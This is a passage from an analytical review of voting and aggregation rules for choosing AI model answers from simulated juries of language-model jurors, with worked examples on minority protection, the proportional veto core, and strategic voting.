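Freedman infers that the choice of rule matters more when jurors' preferences are more diverse. The results for mixed juries are consistent with this, but they come from only three combinations. If the four disagreements had been distributed at random among the 12 combinations, at least two would have fallen among the mixed juries 24 percent of the time.

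Jurors on the twentieth-century juries agree with one another about as little as those on the mixed juries, yet the four rules elect the same answer on all three questions. The rules disagree in two of the six combinations with a rank correlation below 0.1, and in two of the six with a correlation of 0.4 or above. On these figures, the correlation does not help predict whether the choice of rule will matter.

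An earlier version of the paper, from the same year, used a different method and had results that are just as hard to reconcile with a simple link. Its present-day jurors were models fitted to real participants in PRISM. Its historical jurors came from language models trained further on sixteenth- or twentieth-century text, which answered comparisons as invented people of the period, such as a Russian Orthodox monk. The slate on women's rights also had ten answers, but not the same ten:

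| Jury | Jurors | Mean rank correlation | Plurality | IRV | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20th century | 10 | 0.26 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Present day | 10 | −0.09 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| All three | 30 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this version, answer 2 is that men and women have distinct natural roles, and answer 4 is that marriage, property and citizenship should be rethought so that women are truly equal. Answer 5 is that women should have civil rights but that political rights are doubtful, and answer 9 is that it is doubtful whether the law should classify people by sex at all. The rules selected three different winners for the most divided jury, which supports the link between division among jurors and disagreement among rules. But the rules split on the sixteenth-century jury and all agreed on the combined jury, even though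 the two had almost the same correlation. Freedman suggested that the historical jurors were so alike that they formed a two-thirds bloc, but the correlation among the sixteenth-century jurors was 0.05, which seems too low for a bloc.

There is another reason to be careful with that table. When the slate contained only "Yes" and "No", the twentieth-century jury and the combined jury both answered "No" to equal rights. When offered ten longer answers, both elected answer 4, which goes further than a plain yes. The learned basis functions may have responded to something in the long answers other than their position on women's rights. The later version avoids that problem by scoring answers on six named concerns, but it no longer uses real people's preferences.

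Rank correlation is also a poor measure for this purpose, for a reason that has nothing to do with either experiment. For two ballots over *m* answers, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*³ − *m*),

where *d* is the difference between an answer's positions on the two ballots. Every position counts, including those far below any answer that could win.

Suppose 20 jurors rank ten answers in one order and the other ten rank them in the reverse order. The jury contains 235 pairs of jurors who agree perfectly and 200 who disagree perfectly, so the mean correlation is (235 − 200)/435 = 0.08. That is as low as on the twentieth-century juries. But the larger group's favourite has 20 first choices and wins under plurality, IRV and Copeland. It also wins under Borda, with 180 points to 170 for the runner-up.

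Adding seven terrible answers to the 30-seat example produces the opposite case. All 30 jurors rank these answers below T, C and P, and in the same order. The rules still elect the same three winners, but the mean correlation rises from about zero to 0.98 because the jurors now agree on everything except the order of T, C and P, which decides the vote. A few answers that nobody would choose can therefore make a deeply divided jury appear to agree.

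### What may predict disagreement better

The top of the ballots should be more informative. If one answer has a majority of first choices, only Borda can elect another. When no answer has a majority, the main sign that the rules may disagree is an answer that beats the others head to head but has few first choices. Anyone can check the ballots for both conditions before choosing a rule.

The voting rules probably agree on women's rights when the jury is drawn from the twentieth century because its two opposed blocs both rate response 8 highly. The average liberal ranks it first, and the average traditionalist ranks it near the top. It therefore does well in head-to-head contests and collects many Borda points, and the liberals' first-choice votes mean it can also win under plurality and IRV. If liberals were half of that century's population, they would fill about 15 seats on a twentieth-century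 jury but only five on a mixed one. Response 8 could then have enough first-choice votes to win under every rule on the twentieth-century jury but too few to win under plurality on the mixed jury.

This explanation comes from the average weights and the ratings, and nobody has tested it directly. A test would keep the slate and the outlooks fixed and change the size of each bloc one seat at a time. Freedman proposed a similar test in the earlier version, which would vary the relative sizes of the three centuries' cohorts.

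The number of candidates also matters. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) splits an election's ballots into two halves, applies the same voting rule to each, and measures how far apart the two rankings are. The tests included American city elections with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters and between 4 and 25 candidates, all originally decided by IRV. The elections where several rules gave consistent results had few candidates, while those where no rule did had many. The measure compares whole rankings, which have more places to differ when there are more candidates, so the winners may have been more stable than the measure suggests. Still, it is reasonable to expect some instability under any rule when a jury casts only 30 ballots on ten answers.

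### The rule and the luck of the draw

A list of the most frequent winners doesn't show how often each one won. For the mixed jury on marriage, the most frequent IRV winner won in only 41 percent of the 200 draws. The juries in the other 59 percent elected something else, even though they had the same number of seats for each century and voted on the same slate under the same rule.

That figure limits how repeatable the outcome is. If answer *a* wins a share *p*ₐ of draws, two juries drawn independently elect the same answer with probability Σ*p*ₐ². With ten answers, and none above 41 percent, this sum lies between 0.21 and 0.37, so the two juries would elect different answers 63 to 79 percent of the time under the same rule. Agreement is only slightly more likely in the 30-seat example. If its ballots exactly match the shares in a large population, two juries drawn at random from that population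 have the same outright plurality winner slightly less than half the time.

Part of this comes from individual variation and fitting errors, and part from how many jurors of each outlook happen to be drawn. If a century's two outlooks are equally common, ten jurors from that century will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly in about a third of draws. The mixed jury has three such groups, so its mix of outlooks can still vary a lot by chance even when the number of seats per century is fixed.

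Comparing the most frequent winners can exaggerate or conceal the effect of the rule. Suppose one rule elects answer *a* in 52 percent of draws and *b* in 48 percent, while another elects *a* in 48 percent and *b* in 52 percent. The table would show two different winners, although the rules might select different answers for only 4 percent of the juries. Two rules could also each elect *a* most often, in 41 percent of draws, but select different answers for most individual juries.

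The most direct measure of the rule's effect is the share of draws in which two rules elect different answers from the same ballots. The effect of the draw is the share of jury pairs in which the same rule elects different answers from the two juries. Freedman's design produces the data for both. With 200 draws, each share has a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points. The difference between the shares of draws that two answers win is less certain. When both shares are near 40 percent, a lead of less than about 12 points could be chance.

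Larger juries would also help separate the two effects, because the effect of the draw shrinks as juries grow, while a disagreement between rules that exists in the population remains. Simulated jurors cost almost nothing to produce, so repeating the experiment with 300 or 3,000 seats would be a practical way to show which of the four disagreements persist.

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* adds that this kind of luck affects some rules more than others. In its split-ballot test, IRV was the least consistent rule in some of the city elections, even though the cities used it.

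### Limits of hand-set jurors

Freedman acknowledges that the weights she wrote largely determine which response a uniform jury chooses, and the ratings confirm this. On women's rights, the average sixteenth-century traditionalist scores response 6 highest of the ten as long as the juror's loyalty weight is positive. A jury of only such people would elect it under all four rules, which can be predicted from two rows of numbers without holding a vote. The single-century results are therefore not evidence about what people in 1550 or 1950 would have wanted.

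The comparison between voting rules is less circular, because the weights don't obviously determine how 30 different ballots will combine. But the result still depends on the weights. If the twentieth-century liberals had cared more about equality, response 8 might have lost its committed supporters. All the juries also use the same six concerns, and the same two outlooks per century appear in all three questions, so the 12 combinations aren't 12 independent tests. The three questions were chosen to divide the centuries, so they are a poor guide to how often the voting rule would matter for the ordinary questions people ask a chatbot.

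These jurors also cannot object to anything that the six ratings leave out. A sixteenth-century juror model gives response 8 credit for loyalty and proportionality but does not account for any confusion about munitions factories. The jurors cannot distinguish between two answers with the same ratings, even if one is much better argued.

The near-clones are a weaker test of vote-splitting than the design intended. In four cases, two copies received the same ratings, so every juror scores them equally and only tie-breaking can divide their first-choice votes. Response 6 has two near-clones, 4 and 5, which differ from it only by scoring 0 instead of +1 on loyalty. Every juror with a positive weight on loyalty therefore prefers response 6 to both, and the traditionalists' first-choice votes go to it when they might have split three ways. On witchcraft, response 3 scores at least as high as its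 near-clones for every juror who gives positive weight to care and authority. Plurality therefore faced little of the vote-splitting that makes it risky on slates written by a language model, which may be one reason it agreed with IRV on women's rights.

### A simulated referendum in Chicago

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) describes a referendum among prompted language models, one for each of Chicago's 77 community areas. The models chose among 27 transport policies, which combined three levels of sales tax, three transit fares and three fees for drivers. Before voting, each model reasoned about how the policies would affect its community's disposable income, spending, and access to work, shops and services. A conventional transport model supplied the travel times and costs.

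Yan and colleagues used three voting methods. In the first, each model ranked five policies, and instant-runoff voting determined the winner. In the second, each model approved exactly five policies, and the policy with the most approvals won. In the third, each model could approve as many policies as it liked. Policy 10 won under all three methods. It keeps the sales tax at 1 percent, lowers the fare from $1.25 to $0.75 and introduces a driver fee of $0.50 per trip.

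They conclude that the outcome was not very sensitive to the voting method. This is true of their results, but most of the simulated jurors had the same first choice. GPT-4o played all 77 communities in this comparison, and the average tax, fare and fee among its first choices were almost exactly those of Policy 10. In ten repeated rounds of ranked voting, about 3 percent of first choices had a different tax from Policy 10, 6 percent a different fare and 2 percent a different driver fee. At least 88 percent of first choices must therefore have gone to Policy 10, and plurality, IRV, Copeland and Schulze all select a policy that a majority ranks first.

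Each of the three votes also used new ballots, because Yan and colleagues changed the instructions for each method and had the models vote again. If every model had approved the same five policies it ranked, the votes would have been spread across the 27 policies in the same way under ranking and approval. They were slightly more spread out under approval, so at least some models approved different policies from the ones they ranked. The same policy won each time, but if the winner had changed, the experiment couldn't have shown whether the new ballots or the new counting method was responsible.

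Changing who simulated the voters, or the city they lived in, had a much larger effect than changing the method. These are the winners over ten rounds, all under IRV:

| City | Model playing the communities | Local data in the prompt | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | GPT-4o | No | Policy 10 in all ten |
| Chicago | GPT-4o | Yes | Policy 10 in eight, Policy 11 in two |
| Chicago | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Policy 1 in six, Policy 10 in four |
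| Chicago | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Policy 1 in eight, Policy 4 in two |
| Houston | GPT-4o | No | Policy 2 in all ten |

Policy 1 is Policy 10 with the sales tax cut to 0.5 percent. When the prompt included local data, such as incomes and reliance on transit, the two models' juries had no winner in common, even though they represented the same communities and had the same information. The communities' real preferences can't explain that difference, so at least one model must have misrepresented them. The study can't determine which because it has no ballots from Chicago residents.

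Yan and colleagues compared the voting methods only with GPT-4o's jury, which was the least likely to reveal a difference. Claude's jury would have been better for this comparison because its votes were far more dispersed, and its winner changed between rounds even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

A jury like this also represents a city imperfectly. One model stands in for a whole community area, so car owners and bus passengers on the same street share a vote, and an area's population doesn't affect its weight. The ballots don't reflect disagreement within communities, and that disagreement might have denied Policy 10 its majority.

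### Other simulated electorates

*Generative AI voting* (2024) also varies both the voters and the voting method, though mostly to choose several winners. Language models and simpler predictive models stand in for voters in American elections and in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. The budgeting ballots range from a single choice to dividing ten points among the projects. One counting method favours the most popular projects. Another, the method of equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that voter supported. The paper concludes that fair collective choice withstands the models' biases and inconsistencies. This is encouraging for budgets, but it doesn't carry over directly to a jury that selects one answer, because jurors who rank response 6 last get nothing if it wins, while a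 voter whose favourite project loses may still get another project they supported.

Collecting new ballots for each rule causes a further problem when the simulated voters know how the votes will be counted. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) uses the same four rules as Freedman, and describes the rule and the other voters' ballots to each model before it votes. A model with this information may submit a ballot that differs from its true ranking, and the best false ballot under Borda needn't be the best one under IRV. To isolate the effect of counting, experiments should therefore collect the rankings once, without naming a rule, and apply every rule to them.

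Election researchers can do this on a much larger scale with voters generated from statistical models. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* reports how often instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects a candidate who ranks last by other measures, under eight models of voter preferences. When every voter ranks all the candidates, IRV elects the one with the lowest Borda score in at most 12.08 percent of elections, and the one with the most last places in at most 8.53 percent. These rates depend heavily on the voter model. For example, IRV never elects the candidate with the most last places if voters and candidates are placed on a single left-to-right line.

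These conflicts are much stronger than those in Freedman's experiment, where two rules only had to select different answers, so the percentages aren't comparable with her four cases in 12. But they point to the same difficulty with generalising from any one simulation, because how often the voting rule matters depends largely on how the simulated voters' preferences are generated.

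## What minority groups get

A group can hold its full share of the seats on a simulated jury and still have no effect on what the jury chooses. Suppose 16 of 30 jurors rank T, C, P and the other 14 rank P, C, T. The 14 hold 47 percent of the seats, but T wins under all five voting rules. If the ballots follow the same pattern on every question, the 14 always lose. A seat quota can't help them, because they already have their proportional share of the seats.

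The two camps in the original 30-seat example do better under Borda, Copeland and Schulze, which elect C, the second choice of both. This result depends on the six jurors between the camps, who keep either camp from having a majority.

### Averaging weights instead of voting

An alternative to voting is to average people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did to build their summary model of society. Each person then shifts the average slightly toward their own weights. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often a minority gets its way under this method.

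Feffer and colleagues model two groups, and all the members of a group have the same weights. Every set of weights has length 1, and everyone reports truthfully. Each decision is a choice between two options whose features are random, with no direction more likely than another. They count only the disputed cases, in which the two groups prefer different options.

Let *a* be the minority's share of the population and *f* the angle between the two groups' weights. If the majority's weights point along the horizontal axis, the average of everyone's weights is the point

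(1 − *a* + *a* cos *f*, *a* sin *f*).

The angle *t* between this average and the majority's weights therefore satisfies

tan *t* = *a* sin *f* / (1 − *a* + *a* cos *f*).

Because the options are random, two sets of weights *x* degrees apart pick different options in *x*/180 of all pairs. So the groups disagree about *f*/180 of the pairs, and the average picks differently from the majority in *t*/180. The average lies between the two groups, so whenever its choice differs from the majority's, it matches the minority's. The minority therefore gets its choice in *t*/*f* of the pairs the groups disagree about.

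For a minority of 30 percent whose weights lie 60 degrees from the majority's, tan *t* is 0.26/0.85, *t* is about 17 degrees, and the minority wins 17/60 of the disputes, or 28 percent. Other angles give these results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
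| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart, because opposed weights cancel when they are averaged. When the groups are 150 degrees apart, most of the minority's contribution only shortens the average, and little of it changes its direction. Past about 115 degrees, the average turns back towards the majority as the minority moves further away.

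Feffer and colleagues treat this as a defect, and it is one by the standard of proportionality. Averaging still gives the minority more than a vote would, since the minority would lose every dispute if the same people voted between two options. With *a* = 0.3, the minority wins under averaging when the difference between its two scores is more than 7/3 times the difference between the majority's. These are reasonable disputes for it to win, because they are the ones it cares most about relative to the majority, provided that the two groups' scores are comparable.

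Fitted jurors may not meet that condition, since a juror's weights can be shorter merely because the juror answered inconsistently. If the minority's weights were half as long as the majority's, the share of disputes it wins at 90 degrees would fall from 26 to 13 percent. Rescaling all the weights to the same length before averaging would prevent this, but would also discard any real differences in how strongly people feel.

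The other assumptions, that members of a group are identical and that the options are random, are harder to fix. Feffer and colleagues use identical members only to simplify the analysis. They maintain that the problem persists in mixed groups, but they don't measure its size there. The options on a real slate aren't random either. If a language model writes answers that differ mainly on the concern the majority cares about most, the minority could win far fewer disputes than the table suggests.

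Using the median of each weight instead of the average is worse for the minority. In this model, the median equals the majority's weights, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone reports their weights truthfully. Averaging can produce the same result when groups misreport their weights strategically.

### Minority opinions in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine still selects statements by vote, but it lets the participants influence which statements are candidates. The members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model uses these opinions to write 16 possible group statements, a proxy model of each member ranks them, and the Schulze method picks one. The system does this four times, and the members themselves then rank the four winners, again under Schulze. They also critique the winning statement, and the system uses their critiques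 to produce a revised set of statements.

Both of these votes favour majorities. Suppose three of five members think alike, so their proxies rank the same few statements above the rest. Schulze then always picks one of those few, and the other two members choose among four statements that already suit the three. If those two have any influence, it comes mainly when the language model writes the statements, because it is given all five opinions.

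*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* measured how much minority opinions influenced the winning statement, using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Members were sorted into a majority and a minority by whether they had initially agreed or disagreed with a position on the question. A regression predicted the embedding of the winning statement as a weighted mixture of the members' opinions. Minority opinions had weight roughly proportional to the minority's size in the first round, and more than that after the critiques.

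Other findings are less favourable. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that the machine's statements presented the majority's position better than human mediators' did, but found no significant difference in how well they included the minority's. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that participants' own opinions moved towards the majority's after mediation, while those who only read one another's opinions showed no significant shift. The movement was also pronounced in groups that preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may have caused it more than the machine did. Dissenters may have moved because they heard good arguments or because they gave in.

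Chooi and colleagues object that the regression result holds only on average, and they want a guarantee for every group. A minority could have twice its proportional weight in half of the groups and none in the other half, and the average would still look fair. The weight may also fail to show whether the minority got the outcome it wanted, because a statement that describes the minority's worries at length and then recommends what the majority wanted will still resemble the minority's opinions.

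An earlier system by several of the same researchers provides more direct evidence that individual opinions matter. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) sometimes generated a group's consensus statement from only some members' opinions, without telling the group. The excluded members were more likely to dissent from the statement. However, this test only compares including opinions with excluding them, so the same result could occur even if a minority had much less influence than its share of the group.

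Bakker and colleagues also combined the members' predicted scores directly, using several welfare functions, instead of turning the scores into ballots. The functions ranged from a utilitarian one, which gives everyone's score equal weight, to a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which counts only the score of the least satisfied member.

In the blasphemy example, the average traditionalist scored the harshest answer 3.9, the proportionate answer 3.3 and the answer that rejects punishment −1.7. The average progressive scored them −2.6, 1.1 and 3.0. On a jury of 21 such progressives and nine such traditionalists, the proportionate answer has the highest total score, but the answer that rejects punishment would win a plurality vote by 21 to 9. With 22 progressives and eight traditionalists, the answer that rejects punishment has the highest total, 52.4 against 50.6 for the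 proportionate answer. The Rawlsian function selects the proportionate answer on both juries, and would still do so with only one traditionalist.

Adding scores gives some protection to a minority whose feelings are strong or only appear so. If the eight remaining traditionalists had weights twice as long, the proportionate answer would win again, by 77 to 38.8.

### The proportional veto core

For their guarantee, Chooi and colleagues turn to an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. Roughly, a group with 30 percent of the votes should be able to rule out the 30 percent of candidates that it likes least. On a jury of *n* members with a slate of *m* candidates, a group *G* blocks candidate *x* if there is a set *S* of candidates such that every member of *G* prefers everything in *S* to *x*, and

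|*S*|/*m* > 1 − |*G*|/*n*.

The *proportional veto core* consists of the candidates that no group can block.

In the 30-seat example, a group *G* that prefers both of the other candidates to *x* blocks *x* if 2/3 is greater than 1 − |*G*|/30, which requires at least 11 jurors. A group that agrees on only one better candidate needs at least 21. The 17 jurors who rank T last therefore block T, and the 13 who rank P last block P. No group can block C, because nobody ranks it last and only 13 jurors prefer T to it and 11 prefer P, so C is the only candidate in the core. C is also the only candidate in the core when the jury divides 16 to 14, although all five voting rules elect T in that case.

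Chooi and colleagues measure a candidate's distance from the core by adding a quantity ε to the right-hand side of the inequality. The distance, which they call the critical ε, is the smallest ε at which nobody can block the candidate. T's distance is 2/3 + 17/30 − 1 = 0.23, P's is 0.10 and C's is 0. By this measure, P would be less objectionable to its opponents than T.

A finite slate always has at least one candidate in the core, so blocking can't rule out every candidate. One rule that always selects a candidate in the core is *veto by consumption*. Each candidate starts with, say, 30 units, and every juror uses up one unit a minute of whichever remaining candidate they like least. At first, 17 jurors use up T's units and 13 use up P's. T runs out after about 1.8 minutes, when P has about seven units left. Six of the 17 then switch to P and 11 to C, so P loses 19 units a minute and soon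 runs out too. C wins with nearly 26 of its 30 units left.

### How close ordinary voting rules come

To see how often the usual rules pick a statement outside the core, Chooi and colleagues simulated votes on six American political topics. For each vote, they drew 100 adults from a set of synthetic personas and had the language model gpt-5-mini write a statement on behalf of each. The model then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. They applied the voting rules to only a random sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, but computed each winner's distance from the core using all 100 voters and all 100 statements. Each topic had ten sets of personas, with four samples from each.

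With 100 voters and 100 statements, the distance changes in steps of 0.01, so any distance below 0.01 means that the winner is in the core. These are the results for abortion, the topic on which the rules differed most, with healthcare for comparison:

| Method | Mean distance, abortion | Winner in the core, abortion | Mean distance, healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 95% | 0.0003 |
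| Borda | 0.0075 | 88% | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 75% | 0.0030 |
| IRV | 0.0203 | 65% | 0.0063 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 45% | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 58% | 0.0082 |

The veto rule led partly because it is designed to find the core, and the experiment measures distance from the core. Its success was not guaranteed, though, because it had to work from a sample. The order of the other rules is more informative. Borda came closest, as might be expected of a rule that takes account of low rankings. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic, probably because a statement can win with a few first choices from one wing while most other voters rank it near the bottom.

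Schulze misses the core by an average of about 1% of voters. That average includes the three-quarters of cases in which its winner was in the core. In the remaining cases, the average miss is about 4%, and the worst 1% reach 14%. The overall average therefore understates how badly a minority can fare when the winner is outside the core.

All the methods may have looked better on this slate than they would on a more divisive one. The prompt asked each persona to express its own views but also to write a "bridging statement" that seeks common ground, which is presumably why even a random statement was in the core more than half the time. A slate like Freedman's, which she designed to contain opposed answers, would be a harder test.

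A model, not real people, produced all of these rankings. When Chooi and colleagues had the model score every statement, the resulting rankings were often nearly the reverse of the order in which it had read the statements. They removed this effect by having the model repeatedly pick its top ten and bottom ten from the remaining statements, but they didn't check the rankings against people's own. Ballots that real people cast in other settings, including the Habermas Machine experiments, provide some reassurance, because Borda again came closest to the core among the standard rules and plurality did worst.

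The theory behind the method requires much larger samples. Sixteen statements, the number the Habermas Machine draws at a time, have at least an 81 percent chance of including one within 0.1 of the core for the whole population. Identifying such a statement is harder. Chooi and colleagues' procedure, in which randomly chosen voters strike out one statement at a time, needs about 10,800 statements to do so with 95 percent certainty in every possible population. Their lower bound shows that the requirement grows with 1/ε² for any procedure. Samples of 20 did well in the experiment because ordinary disagreements are easier than the worst case. That result is encouraging, but it does not provide the guarantee that motivated the approach.

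### Compromises written by a language model

An operator could skip the vote and ask a language model for a fair compromise. Chooi and colleagues tested this with four prompts. One gave the model only the topic, another added the 20 sampled statements, and the last two also added either the voters' rankings or their personas. With the general population of personas, the compromises on abortion had mean distances between 0.0030 and 0.0103, about as good as those from Borda or Schulze.

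The results were much worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, a model that knew only the topic wrote statements with a mean distance of 0.2775. This fell to 0.2313 when the model saw the statements, 0.1980 when it saw the rankings and 0.1065 when it saw the personas. A statement taken at random from other personas in the full set scored 0.1360, better than three of the four prompts. Veto by consumption stayed at 0.0013.

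For progressive voters, the same four prompts produced distances between 0.0055 and 0.0185. The model's compromises on abortion were evidently much closer to the middle of progressive opinion than of conservative opinion. Abortion was the extreme case, and under every prompt the model's healthcare compromises suited conservatives better than a random statement did. The labels are also rough, because they came from a keyword search that counted libertarians as conservatives.

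All the voters in this experiment were conservative, so it doesn't show what happens to a conservative minority on a mixed jury. It does show that a model's judgment about what compromise is reasonable can be a poor substitute for asking the people concerned. Even with descriptions of the 20 voters in its prompt, the model did about 80 times worse on abortion than a simple procedure that used their rankings.

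### The price of a veto

The core protects any group that is large enough, whatever its reasons. On a slate of ten answers, ten of 30 jurors can block the three they like least if they agree on which three those are. Ten jurors who all voted like Freedman's average twenty-first-century progressive could block response 6, which refuses women's rights on religious grounds. Ten who all voted like her average sixteenth-century traditionalist could also block three answers, presumably including those that give women the most rights. An operator who wants the first veto has to accept the second or decide openly that some views don't deserve protection.

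A veto also takes into account each juror's lowest-ranked answers, which plurality voting ignores. How well this protects a minority depends on how accurately the juror models predict which answers the people they represent would find unacceptable. If a prompted model portrays a minority as outsiders imagine it, the minority's simulated jurors may veto the wrong answer.

A veto rule, like Copeland and Schulze, can elect a bland answer with too little content to offend anyone. On a long slate the core may contain many answers, and Chooi and colleagues suggest electing the one with the highest Borda score. This favours answers that people like, although an empty answer that everyone ranks third of ten would still score well. Keeping such answers off the slate seems a better defence.

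The most serious weakness is that how much a group can block depends on the slate. Suppose the language model adds two copies of T to the 30-seat example, and every juror ranks both directly below T. The 13 jurors in T's camp now prefer three of the five candidates to C, and they can block C because 3/5 is greater than 17/30. The 17 who dislike T prefer only two of the five to T, and they cannot block T because 2/5 is less than the 13/30 they would need to exceed. The core now contains only T, although no juror has changed how they rank T, C and P.

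To get a slate that voters would accept, Chooi and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random and writing a statement for each, as they do in their experiment. Each statement then counts in proportion to how many people would write it. In the 30-seat example, if each juror contributes their favourite, T makes up 13/30 of the slate, P 11/30 and C 6/30. C is then again the only candidate in the core.

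But the same method does not protect the 14 jurors in the 16 to 14 case. Nobody there has C as a favourite, so T makes up 16/30 of the slate and P the other 14/30. To block T, the 14 would need to prefer more than 16/30 of the slate to it, and they prefer only 14/30, so T is the only answer in the core. Even if somebody adds C to the slate, it has no weight, and the 16 jurors who prefer T can block it. Chooi and colleagues prove a general result for slates that reflect how much voters value each answer. If a majority ranks an answer first and that answer accounts for more than half of the total value, it is the only one in the core. They present this as a sensible feature, and it may be, but it leaves the minority no better off than an ordinary vote would. The veto protected the 14 earlier because C made up a third of the slate, and blocking power does little for a minority unless compromises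 have substantial weight in the slate.

### Leaving it to chance, or to the worst-off

Random dictatorship protects minorities without requiring compromise. The operator draws one juror at random and adopts that juror's first choice. Feffer and colleagues note that a minority then wins disputes in proportion to its numbers, and nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. To protect minorities this way, the operator must draw again for each question. If one draw settles how a system behaves from then on, a 30 percent minority has a 30 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing.

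Feffer and colleagues cite work that criticizes random dictatorship for leaving too much to chance and ignoring everyone except the person drawn. That objection seems stronger when the method settles one momentous question than when it chooses among answers to thousands of small ones. Even so, two users who ask a chatbot the same question could get opposite answers for no reason either could accept. The method is also poor at finding compromises. In the 30-seat example, it elects T 43 percent of the time, P 37 percent and C only 20 percent.

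A worst-off-first rule makes the opposite choice. One version that needs only ballots elects the candidate whose lowest position on any ballot is highest. The differences are easiest to see if the jury consists of two blocs, one ranking T, C, P and the other P, C, T, and the three candidates count equally:

| Size of the two blocs | All five voting rules | Random dictatorship | Worst-off-first | Veto core |
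|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 14 | T | T 53%, P 47% | C | C |
| 20 and 10 | T | T 67%, P 33% | C | T and C |
| 21 and 9 | T | T 70%, P 30% | C | T |
| 29 and 1 | T | T 97%, P 3% | C | T |

Worst-off-first gives one dissenter the same power as 14. This is hard to defend on a jury of models, where the one dissenting ballot might be a fitting error. The rule is also fragile, because a single extra juror who ranked C last would leave all three candidates tied. Under the core, a bloc's power grows with its size, but in large steps. With three candidates, a bloc of 11 gets the compromise, while a bloc of nine gets nothing. More candidates make the steps smaller. With ten, nine jurors can block two candidates, and any four who agree on the worst candidate can block it.

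An operator can combine a veto with a vote. Chooi and colleagues mention restricting an ordinary voting rule, such as Schulze or Borda, to candidates in the core, which are those that survive the vetoes. On a slate written by a language model, it would make sense to merge duplicate answers first, so that two spare copies of T can't give its supporters a veto over C. Chooi and colleagues would probably object, since they consider a statement's frequency meaningful. The operator would also have to identify duplicates by their content rather than by the ballots, because C and P count as clones in the original example, and merging them would remove the compromise that the veto is meant to protect.

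## Strategic behaviour by participants, models and operators

Several parties can try to steer a simulated vote. Participants choose how to answer the comparisons that determine their juror models. A juror that is a language-model agent may submit a ballot that differs from the true ranking of the person it represents. The model that writes the slate limits what the jury can choose, and the operator usually picks the jurors and the voting rule.

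### When a false ballot pays

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem (Allan Gibbard, 1973; Mark Satterthwaite, 1975) covers rules that accept any ranking as a ballot, always choose a single winner without using chance, and allow each of at least three candidates to win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if one voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins.

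Plurality, IRV, Borda, Copeland and Schulze all meet these conditions once the operator fixes an order for breaking ties, and none is a dictatorship. Each is therefore open to manipulation in some profile, though the theorem doesn't establish how often such profiles occur. With only two candidates, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less.

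In the 30-seat example, 13 jurors rank T, C, P, 11 rank P, C, T, and 6 rank C, P, T. Under IRV, C drops out and P beats T by 17 to 13, so T's supporters get their last choice. If four of them submit C, T, P instead, P has 11 first choices, C has 10 and T has 9. T drops out, its 9 ballots go to C, and C beats P by 19 to 11. All 13 of T's supporters prefer this result. If only three of them switched, T would have 10 first choices to C's 9, so C would drop out and P would still beat T by 17 to 13.

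P's supporters can't undo this by changing their ballots. C has 10 first choices from other jurors, which leaves 20 for T and P, so T and P can't both finish ahead of C. At most, P's supporters could force a three-way tie.

The same profile gives jurors less opportunity under some of the other rules. If a tie doesn't count as a change of winner, these are the smallest groups that gain by misreporting:

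| Voting rule | Honest winner | Smallest group that gains | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | T | Three supporters of C put P first | P |
| IRV | P | Four supporters of T put C first | C |
| Borda | C | None | – |
| Copeland | C | None | – |
| Schulze | C | None | – |

Under Borda, T's supporters cannot make T win. They already give T as many points as they can, and it has only 26 of the 90. C and P share the other 64, so one of them must have at least 32. If five of T's supporters ranked C last to hurt it, P would win. Under Copeland, three of P's supporters can create a cycle and a three-way tie by ranking C below T, but they gain only if the operator breaks ties in favour of P.

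Borda can be less resistant than this. When 16 jurors rank T > C > P, 11 rank P > C > T and 3 rank C > P > T, C beats T by 33 points to 32. Two of T's supporters can elect T by ranking C last, and one is enough if ties go to T. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as those that elect the Condorcet winner. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* also cites a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit in which more than 100,000 neural networks learned to manipulate eight voting methods with limited information. In that study, Borda was comparatively easy to manipulate and IRV comparatively hard, the reverse of the 30-seat example.

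### Manipulating a fitted juror

Participants with fitted juror models never fill in a ballot, which makes this kind of manipulation harder. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that voters need some information about the election to strategise. Under plurality, the current scores are enough. To carry out the IRV plan, T's supporters would also need to know which candidate will drop out first, where its ballots will go, and that at least four T supporters will take part. They would need to know this when they answer the comparisons, possibly before anyone has written the slate.

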